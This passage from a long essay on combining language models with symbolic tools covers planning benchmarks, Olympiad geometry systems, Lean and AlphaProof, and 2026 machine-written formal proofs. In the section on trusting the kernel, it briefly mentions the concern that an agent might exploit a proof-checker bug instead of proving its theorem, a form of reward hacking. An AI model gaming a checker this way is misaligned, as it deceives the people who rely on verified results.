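| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as LAMA when the names were ordinary, but far fewer when they were random. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the competition winner with ordinary names and almost as many with random ones. Switching to random names made DeepSeek-R1 solve 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer.

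Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that, even with random names, it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But it never recognised the other four, and it still solved 134 tasks there with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary ones. In the domains it recognised, it also solved seven fewer tasks with random names. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success, and its performance is nearly as independent of content as people expect built-in logic to be.

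When Debnath and colleagues renamed the terms of Blocksworld a few at a time, the share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions broke the rules or the required format.

The planners also kept some advantages. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 lift tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36, and it solved about twice as many planetary rover tasks as Gemini did. Planners use far less computing power, and an optimal planner can guarantee that its plan is the shortest, which no language model can do.

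Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, argue that language models can find the shortest plans too. Their problems involved digging blocks out of many towers and stacking them in a given order. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to dig out, while LAMA failed or produced wasteful plans beyond about 25. Gemini still succeeded when the researchers rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, though it began to fail at smaller sizes. However, the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, and the problems were easier than they look because each wanted block was in a different tower. A solver can uncover these blocks one by one and then stack them, and a short formula gives the length of the best plan. When the researchers put two wanted blocks in each tower, Gemini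 solved about as many problems as before (58%), but it found the shortest plan for 10% of problems, down from 21%. Gemini seems to have learned a good strategy for this kind of problem, whereas LAMA had to search without one.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Between the o1 and GPT-5 results, a paper from Apple persuaded many people that reasoning models could not really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has

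$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon scored zero. As they approached that point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the experiment. The longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and models sometimes stopped, remarking that the list was getting too long. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river without anyone being left with the wrong companions. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs,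 yet the Apple researchers had counted these cases as failures by the models. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They mostly succeeded, although he ran only a few trials.

The Apple researchers then dropped the impossible crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They argued that the models went wrong long before they ran out of space. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) supported them on Tower of Hanoi. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four.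 It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Output limits therefore do not explain the collapse, but the models may still have had the right method. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 28% with eight and less than 1% with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that results on a version of the puzzle fit this pattern of small random errors adding up. A constant error rate can't fully explain the failures, since Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Still, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divided the 20-disk puzzle among many calls to a language model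 and made all of the more than one million moves correctly.

The dispute concerned older models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro reached considerably higher levels of difficulty than Claude 3.7 Sonnet before failing. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning, because a known procedure determines every move, so the player doesn't have to search for a solution. It mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without error, which an ordinary program does perfectly.

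### A checker for the model's plans

One remedy for slips is to have a program check each plan and return any errors to the model, which then tries again. Any plan that passes is valid under the stated rules. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) allowed o1-preview up to ten rounds of this. On the larger Blocksworld problems, its score rose from about 24% to 98.2% after seven rounds. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it rose from 12.7% to 43.6%.

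Some of this gain comes from having more attempts. If every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success, seven attempts without feedback would solve about 85% of the Blocksworld problems and 61% of the Sokoban ones. The actual Blocksworld result is better than that, so the feedback probably helped. The Sokoban result is worse, which suggests that the model kept failing on the same puzzles. More checking can't solve those puzzles unless the model eventually produces a correct plan.

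For Blocksworld the arrangement has little practical value, because a planner can solve the problems alone. It is more useful where people can check a plan easily but have no efficient planner for the problem. With it, o1-preview's score on a set of travel itineraries rose from 10% to 65%. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies the same idea to robots and works with any PDDL domain. However, the smaller model it used, Qwen3-32B, still needed a higher limit on reasoning when the names were misleading.

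### Models that write the heuristic

A language model can also write a heuristic for a planner instead of proposing plans itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model a domain file, two sample tasks and examples of heuristics for two other domains, and asked it to write a heuristic as a Python program. They did this 25 times per domain, tried the programs on practice tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used that program to guide its search on new tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, the practice tasks had at most 29 blocks, and the test tasks had up to 488.

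DeepSeek-R1's program for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block that is not where the goal requires it to be, and 2 for every block on top of such a block. In the three-block example, it compares with the general heuristic as follows:

| Situation | Actions really needed | General heuristic | DeepSeek-R1's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After moving C to the table | 4 | 4 | 2 |
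| After stacking B on C | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The general heuristic doesn't distinguish the good first move from the bad one. DeepSeek-R1's estimates are all too low, but they rank the three situations correctly, which is what the search needs.

The planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics and 243 with a standard general heuristic. The best general heuristic, the one in the table, solved 324 in a much faster planner. The strongest earlier method for learning heuristics, which trains separately on each domain, solved 371. In Spanner, a domain where a worker must collect tools along a corridor and can't walk back, DeepSeek-R1's program solved 70 tasks and every general heuristic solved 30. A heuristic that ignores the way actions make facts false counts a spanner left behind as still reachable. The model-written program assigns a spanner to each nut and adds a heavy penalty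 if there are too few spanners. But in Floortile, where robots paint a floor, DeepSeek-R1's program solved 4 tasks and the best general heuristic solved 14.

This is close to the division of labour that Turing's remarks suggested. The plans stay valid however bad the heuristic is. The planner also runs without the language model, so a single program works for every later task in the domain.

### Who writes the domain?

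Cyc's developers wrote more than 1,100 special reasoners by hand, while DeepSeek-R1 generated 25 candidate heuristics for a new domain for about 77 cents. Each heuristic is as confined to its domain as anything in Cyc, since a rule about blocks is useless for lifts. But the main objection to hand-coding was that people had to start again for every subject, and this matters much less when a learned system can do the work in minutes or hours. The generality is then in the model that writes the heuristics, and the model acquired it through training.

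People still supplied the domain files in these experiments, but language models can do part of that job. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some could write missing actions for a domain. For problems that are awkward to express in PDDL, *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) states the rules in an ordinary programming language instead. According to *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), LLM+P, in which a model writes the PDDL and a planner solves the problem, does well on Blocksworld but much worse on parcel delivery and on a robot that carries things between rooms. The paper suggests that Blocksworld is easier because it appears in so many PDDL tutorials. Training a model on feedback from a planner greatly improved its results, even on disguised Blocksworld.

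Mistakes in a domain file are more serious than mistakes in a heuristic. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a planner to test whether model-written files run, but like a translation into logic, a file can run and still be wrong. If a model leaves out the condition that a block must be clear before the hand can lift it, the planner will produce plans that pull blocks from the bottom of a tower, and a checker that reads the same file will approve them.

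## Olympiad geometry: a specialised engine with and without learning

A planner's domain file lists every action the planner may take, but a geometry proof can depend on a point that no such list contains. The problem never mentions this point, so the solver has to draw it, and there are infinitely many places to put it. In January 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and New York University published AlphaGeometry, which uses a hand-written engine to make deductions and a trained network to choose new points. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students.

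### Drawing the missing point

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with the school exercise of proving that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C.

AlphaGeometry starts by running its engine, which has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" wherever they fit the diagram. The other writes equalities between angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and eliminates variables. For example, it deduces that *b* = *d* from *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. The engine alternates between the two parts until neither produces anything new.

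In this exercise they stop without a proof. The diagram has only one triangle, so there is no other triangle to compare it with. (The ancient geometer Pappus compared it with its own mirror image, but the engine did not find that proof.) The language model then suggests a new point, D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine tries again:

1. AB = AC (given).
2. BD = DC (D is the midpoint of BC).
3. AD is a side of both triangle ABD and triangle ACD.
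4. The two triangles therefore have equal sides, so angle ABD equals angle ACD.
5. B, D and C lie on one line, so these are also the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

On harder problems the model may suggest several points before the engine finishes the proof. As with other learned search control, a bad suggestion can only waste time, because an extra point doesn't change the rest of the figure.

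The model needed examples of useful new points, but few human proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so Trinh and colleagues had the engine produce the examples. They generated nearly a billion random diagrams, let the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that were not needed to state the conclusion. For example, one proof that line HA is perpendicular to BC used two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line. The researchers moved such points from the problem to the proof, so that the model would learn to add them itself. This gave 100 million different theorems with proofs, including 9 million with added points. None of the 30 test problems was among these theorems.

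### What the trained model added

Trinh and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately, along with other ways of choosing new points:

| System | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Full engine (rules and algebra) | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points chosen by older hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine with points suggested by the trained model) | 25 |

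The engine accounts for more than half of AlphaGeometry's score. With the trained model, it solved eleven more problems than it did alone, and seven more than it did with hand-written heuristics and a similar amount of computation. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs. On 231 mostly easier problems, the engine with hand-written heuristics solved 92.2% and AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, so the learned suggestions helped most on the hard problems.

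This looks like strong evidence for learning, but it depends on how good the hand-written alternatives were, and other researchers soon improved them.

### Geometry as algebra

One alternative needs no new points. The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published a method in the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations about the coordinates of its points. The school exercise shows the idea. Put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The premise AB = AC then simplifies to *c*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if the two sides rise equally steeply from the base, which simplifies to *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0. The two expressions are related by

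$$c \times \underbrace{y(c-2x)}_{\text{goal}} \;=\; y \times \underbrace{c(c-2x)}_{\text{premise}}$$

The premise makes the right side zero, so the left side is zero too, and the goal must hold as long as *c* is not zero. If *c* were zero, B and C would be the same point and there would be no triangle. Wu's method finds such exceptions automatically. On Olympiad problems, the polynomials can become very large, and the resulting proof is hard for a person to follow.

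Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran it on a laptop and solved 15, although their software could not express four of the problems. The method solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each. On most of the problems it did not solve, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

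With no trained model, Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21 problems, only four fewer than the full AlphaGeometry system. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full system had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. The average IMO gold medallist would have solved about 25.9 problems and the average silver medallist 22.9, although contestants could earn partial credit and had to work from problems stated in ordinary language.

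### Points placed at random

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept the idea of adding points but removed the neural network. They first rewrote the engine to run about 20 times faster. The engine solved 15 problems by itself. When a program added points at random and reran the engine after each attempt, it solved 25, the same number reported for AlphaGeometry.

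The full system, HAGeo, chooses points by hand-written heuristics and solved 28 problems. It measures an accurate drawing of the problem and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint of a segment that happens to lie on a circle. The older heuristics used fixed templates, such as "if M is the midpoint of AB and N is the midpoint of CD, add the midpoint of AD". In each attempt, HAGeo picks up to six of these coincidence points, with some random ones for variety, and runs the engine. The drawing is used only to choose points, and the engine still has to prove any fact it uses.

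The 30 problems had been public for nearly two years by then, and many are fairly easy by Olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 more, with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7 given by users of a mathematics platform:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 73.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 77.7% |
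| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| 5 to 7 | 65 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| All | 409 | 43.3% | 49.9% | 64.3% |

The comparison puts AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage. It used its own slower engine and ran on a single 64-core machine, whereas its designers had run it on 10,000 processors with a much wider search. The results therefore show that a fast engine can make up for poor suggestions by trying a large number of them, but not that random points are as good as learned ones when the engine is the same.

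Learning was thus one way to reach 25 on this benchmark, but not a necessary one. In early 2024 it beat the hand-written heuristics then available, without anyone having to work out what makes a point useful. Two years later, people understood this well enough to write a short list of rules that did better.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger case for learning. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30 problems. On a larger set of 50, which covers every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, its engine solved 16 alone and 42 with several trained models suggesting points. The engine also cut the average time on 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to under four seconds. But nobody has reported how many of the 50 it would solve with points chosen at random or by HAGeo's heuristics.

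AlphaGeometry2 also depended heavily on search. When each model gave only its most likely suggestion, with no search over alternatives, the system solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed new points. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved 9. The models had learned which kinds of points were promising, but they could seldom pick the right one on the first try.

### What the language can't express

The engine works only on problems that someone has stated in its formal language. AlphaGeometry's language had nine kinds of statement, such as that three points lie on a line or that two angles are equal. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, it could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It could not express problems that involve finding the size of an angle, adding up several lengths, or describing the path of a moving point.

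DeepMind's researchers added these one at a time and raised the figure to 88%. They also changed the engine to handle two names for the same point, which helps with a common style of proof, and wrote a program to draw diagrams for problems that don't define their points one after another. The other 12% of problems involve solid geometry, inequalities, nonlinear equations or an unspecified number of points. AlphaGeometry2 could not represent six of the eight problems it failed to solve. The other two require advanced techniques that nobody had built into the engine.

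Cyc grew in a similar way, with people extending it whenever something new came up. Geometry is a much smaller subject than common sense, so the extensions came close to covering it, but they don't help with algebra or number theory. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) still describes AlphaGeometry's language as "a specialist's tool". At the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind needed a separate system, AlphaProof, for the other subjects.

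The restriction comes from the engine more than from the model. When Trinh and colleagues translated all the training data into English and trained a new model on it, the system solved as many problems as before. They suggest that their training method could work in other fields, as AlphaZero's did in other games. But each field would need a way to represent its objects, a generator of random problems, an engine, and a procedure for tracing conclusions back to their premises. They acknowledge that building a powerful engine takes deep expertise in the field.

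People also had to translate the problems into a formal language. For AlphaGeometry, they did this by hand. For AlphaGeometry2, Google's Gemini model correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the language could express. For HAGeo, GPT-4o produced a translation that passed numerical checks for less than a fifth of the problems, and people corrected the rest. Both language models are old now, so current ones would probably do better. Still, when a person has to translate a problem, that may take much longer than the seconds the system needs to prove it.

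### General models without an engine

Chervonyi and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, and neither solved any of the 50 problems. A few months later, in July 2025, general models from OpenAI and Google each wrote a full proof in English of that year's IMO geometry problem and earned gold-medal scores overall.

By 2026 this was no longer unusual. That year's geometry question, problem 2, was hard, and the median contestant scored 1 out of 7. Contestants were given a triangle, the midpoints of two sides, and two more points fixed by conditions on angles, and had to prove that the centre of a certain circle is equally far from both midpoints. The solution in Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) adds eight points to the diagram.

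Cline, a company that makes a programming tool, gave eight language models the 2026 problems in English, with no internet access and no engine. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 7 out of 7 on the geometry problem. The other six models scored between 0 and 4 on it, although four of them got full marks on three of the other problems. Cline kept each model's best score from several attempts and used language models as graders, so these scores are probably too high. But Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, also reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks on all six problems, including the geometry problem.

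These models are far more general than AlphaGeometry, as problem 4 of the same Olympiad shows. One player repeatedly cuts a paper triangle in two, the other throws one piece away, and the solver must say for which angles the first player can always win. The problem is about triangles, but AlphaGeometry2's language cannot describe players, choices or an unlimited number of cuts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored full marks on this problem and also solved questions about number theory and functions.

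The specialised systems remain fast and cheap to run. HAGeo solved the geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 in under 20 seconds each without a graphics processor, and Wu's method runs on a laptop. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on all six 2026 problems cost $3.23, or about 54 cents a problem, and running Claude Fable 5 on them cost $17.20. The difference hardly matters for a single Olympiad problem, especially if someone would otherwise have to translate it by hand for a specialised system. It would matter to anyone generating or checking millions of theorems, as AlphaGeometry's designers did for its training.

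A general model can also use an engine. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, in which a language model proposes points and intermediate claims, an engine checks them, and the model revises its plan. It solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry2, after training on 13,000 geometry examples compared with AlphaGeometry2's 300 million. However, it needed up to 256 attempts per problem, and the 13,000 examples don't include the data the model was trained on before geometry.

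The best remaining reason to use an engine is certainty, but its proofs are reliable only if its code is correct. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs was wrong, which lowers its score to 24. Step 9 of its proof for a 2020 problem relied on three points lying on a line, which the engine had not proved. They thought a programming error was the likely cause, and had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's proofs on the 30 problems by hand. Programmers can correct a faulty rule once and rerun every proof that used it. A general model's English proofs can't be rechecked this way, so a person or another model has to read each one from beginning to end.

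## Mathematical proof: learned search with a built-in checker

AlphaGeometry's rules apply only to geometry. Resolution, the rule that combines two statements by cancelling what one asserts and the other denies, is general enough for most of mathematics. J. Alan Robinson published it in 1965, and his advance was to make it work with variables. Take two facts about whole numbers:

1. Either *x* is not less than *y*, or *y* is not less than *z*, or *x* is less than *z*.
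2. *n* is less than *n* + 1.

The first is a roundabout way to write that if *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*, then *x* < *z*. It begins by denying that *x* < *y*, and the second asserts that *n* < *n* + 1. Robinson's procedure finds the most general values that make these two parts match, which are *n* = *x* and *y* = *x* + 1. The matching parts cancel, leaving

3. Either *x* + 1 is not less than *z*, or *x* is less than *z*.

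In other words, if *x* + 1 is less than *z*, so is *x*. This single step covers every whole number, whereas earlier programs had to substitute particular values.

If a statement follows from the premises in first-order logic, which has variables for things but not for their properties, a resolution program that tries every combination in turn will eventually prove it. But there is no limit on how long this can take. Line 3 combines with itself to give an endless series of true statements, almost none of them useful, starting with "if *x* + 2 is less than *z*, so is *x*" and then the same for *x* + 3.

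E and Vampire are two of the strongest modern provers of this kind. They have an extra rule for replacing equals with equals, discard statements that others make redundant, and mostly work on short statements first. People wrote most of this guidance by hand. The provers do best when a problem has few premises and the lines of its proof stay short, as in the Robbins algebra problem that EQP settled. Mathematicians also use them to fill small gaps in longer proofs. The provers do badly when they must pick a few premises from a large library, or when a proof needs a new idea, such as a definition that appears nowhere in the problem.

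### A small program that checks any proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted component called the kernel.

In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If *h* is such a function and *a* is a proof of A, then applying *h* to *a* gives a proof of B. To accept this step, the kernel only has to confirm that *h* takes proofs of A as input and that *a* is one. Many programming languages do the same kind of check when they reject an attempt to take the square root of a piece of text.

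Writing out every step like this would be tedious, so people use tactics, short commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction on *n*". Each tactic is a program that writes the detailed proof for the kernel. The kernel checks whatever the tactic produces, so a faulty or badly chosen tactic can't get a false theorem accepted.

The kernel's rules don't mention numbers, triangles or any other particular subject. People define those in Lean itself. AlphaGeometry's designers had to extend their system to handle moving points, but a Lean user can write a new definition. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions by over 700 contributors.

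This generality used to take a great deal of labour. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years, in proof assistants other than Lean. Quanta Magazine (2021) described how mathematicians used Lean to check a proof by Peter Scholze, who was not entirely sure of it himself. People both found the proof and translated it into Lean.

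A program that writes its own Lean proofs faces the old search problem on a larger scale. If a proof needs just two of Mathlib's theorems in the right order, the program has about 90 billion ordered pairs to choose from.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind trained a neural network to make these choices. The result was AlphaProof, and the Lean website dates the *Nature* paper on its Olympiad performance to November 2025. The method has five parts:

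1. **Translation.** A language model translated about a million problems from English into Lean, usually in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many were mistranslations, but this did little harm, since a mistranslated problem is still a precise problem. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.
2. **Early training.** The network trained on computer code and mathematical text, then on proofs that people had written for Mathlib.
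3. **Search.** At each point Lean reports what remains to be proved. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the suggestions. If a tactic splits the problem into several parts, the program has to prove all of them, so it judges the tactic by the hardest part.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** When the kernel accepts a proof or disproof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to find similar ones.
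5. **Variants of the test problem.** If AlphaProof can't solve a hard problem, a language model writes a large number of related ones, such as special cases and stronger or weaker versions. AlphaProof trains on these and keeps returning to the original.

People translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

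The kernel is a much stricter source of rewards than a program that compares final answers, because it rejects any proof with a faulty step. AlphaProof is also more general than AlphaGeometry, because one network handled both algebra and number theory. But it failed on both combinatorics problems, and its need for extra training on single problems counts against it under Chollet's measure, which penalizes experience.

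### Gold medals in ordinary prose

The general models from OpenAI and Google that earned gold-medal scores in July 2025 each solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, for 35 points. They worked in English, without Lean, and people graded their proofs, as they do for contestants. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, solved the same five.

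A model could write Olympiad-level proofs without using a checker as it worked. These proofs were a few pages long, and experts could read them in an afternoon. The largest proofs of 2026 are longer and take experts more than an afternoon to read.

### Old proofs, newly checked

In 2026 language models took over most of the work of writing Lean, a task that researchers call autoformalisation. Hales recounts that in September 2025 people still had to help the company Math Inc.'s system whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. Six months later, in March 2026, the company announced a formal proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions.

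Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. People took one work-year for every 25,000 lines of the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and at that rate 13 million lines would take 520 work-years. This comparison overstates the difference, because models write longer code than they need to. For example, Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 when it was tidied.

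Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a human effort to formalise the theorem, compiled and checked Claude's version. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the proof follows the early literature faithfully and adds essentially nothing to mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem had been proved. Claude's argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above, but other mathematicians had already formalised a proof for the smaller odd primes. The two proofs can be combined because each has an exact formal statement.

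The second project found mistakes in a published proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The proof that mathematicians have a complete list of them fills about 15,000 pages by about 100 authors. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but the agents had to depart from the published proof more significantly at 34 points.

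The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a claim in Walter's 1986 proof was false, with one group as a counterexample. The company worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to repair the gap with a new theorem. Needing a proof that would pass the kernel helped with discovery here by showing people and agents where the mathematics needed work.

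### New proofs, in prose first

Most of the new theorems of 2026 came about in the opposite order, with the proof first and the Lean version, if any, later. On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of results from an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average computation was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company promises to release more Lean versions as it obtains them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code.

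On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The 1991 conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture about the space needed to turn a needle, which people had settled in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data and explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Claude found an earlier result, about the Riemann zeta function, and offered to write it up. According to Anthropic, two mathematicians then studied the argument while Claude and an employee prepared a version in Lean.

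The models therefore did not need a finished Lean proof to find most of these results, but they may have needed a checker during training. OpenAI's October 6 announcement gives only the average computation per result and does not explain how the company trained the model, so readers can't tell from it how much of the model's skill came from a proof checker's rewards.

Proofs without Lean were also less reliable. By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three of the roughly 400 papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but the true share with errors could be higher, since mathematicians had had little time to read the rest. Mathematicians have begun to change their habits. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

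### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to 17 million lines.

In Alpöge's account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The discovery thus involved human judgment as well as learned skill. No conventional paper exists. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version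 passed 250,000 pages before he dismissed it as slop.

An unchecked proof of this size would be worth very little, because even rare errors add up over a long proof. A writer who averaged one mistake per million lines would have about one chance in 24 million of writing 17 million lines without any. Many mistakes are easy to repair, as most of those in the classification of simple groups were, but someone has to find them first. With a kernel, the writer learns of each mistake immediately and can correct it before building on it. Without Lean, Alpöge could hardly have known that the ideas behind the Riemann proof worked, though Lean may not have supplied them.

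AlphaProof closely fits the division of labour that Turing's remarks suggested, in which learning controls the search and built-in logic makes the result certain. The later systems fit it less well, because they learned more than the term "search control" implies. Claude had to read research papers, decide which intermediate theorems to prove and work out details missing from the papers. Formally, these are still choices among permitted steps, but the options are unlimited, as they are when choosing new points in a geometry proof. The prose proofs depart further from this division, because the model also makes the inferences and mostly gets them right.

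### How far to trust the kernel

The other half of the division, the built-in checker, holds up better, although errors in its code can make the kernel wrong. A programming error probably caused AlphaGeometry's one faulty published proof, and Lean has had errors too. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, writes that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs and that people soon found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem, a form of reward hacking, but Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

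The remedy was more built-in logic. Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with its own formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians were running the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the results. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

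### What the theorem says

A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore lists four criteria for accepting the proof, the first being that the formal statement has its intended meaning. The others are that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid.

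The statement was unusually easy to check. Riemann's zeta function takes a complex number *s*, which has a real part and an imaginary part. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is

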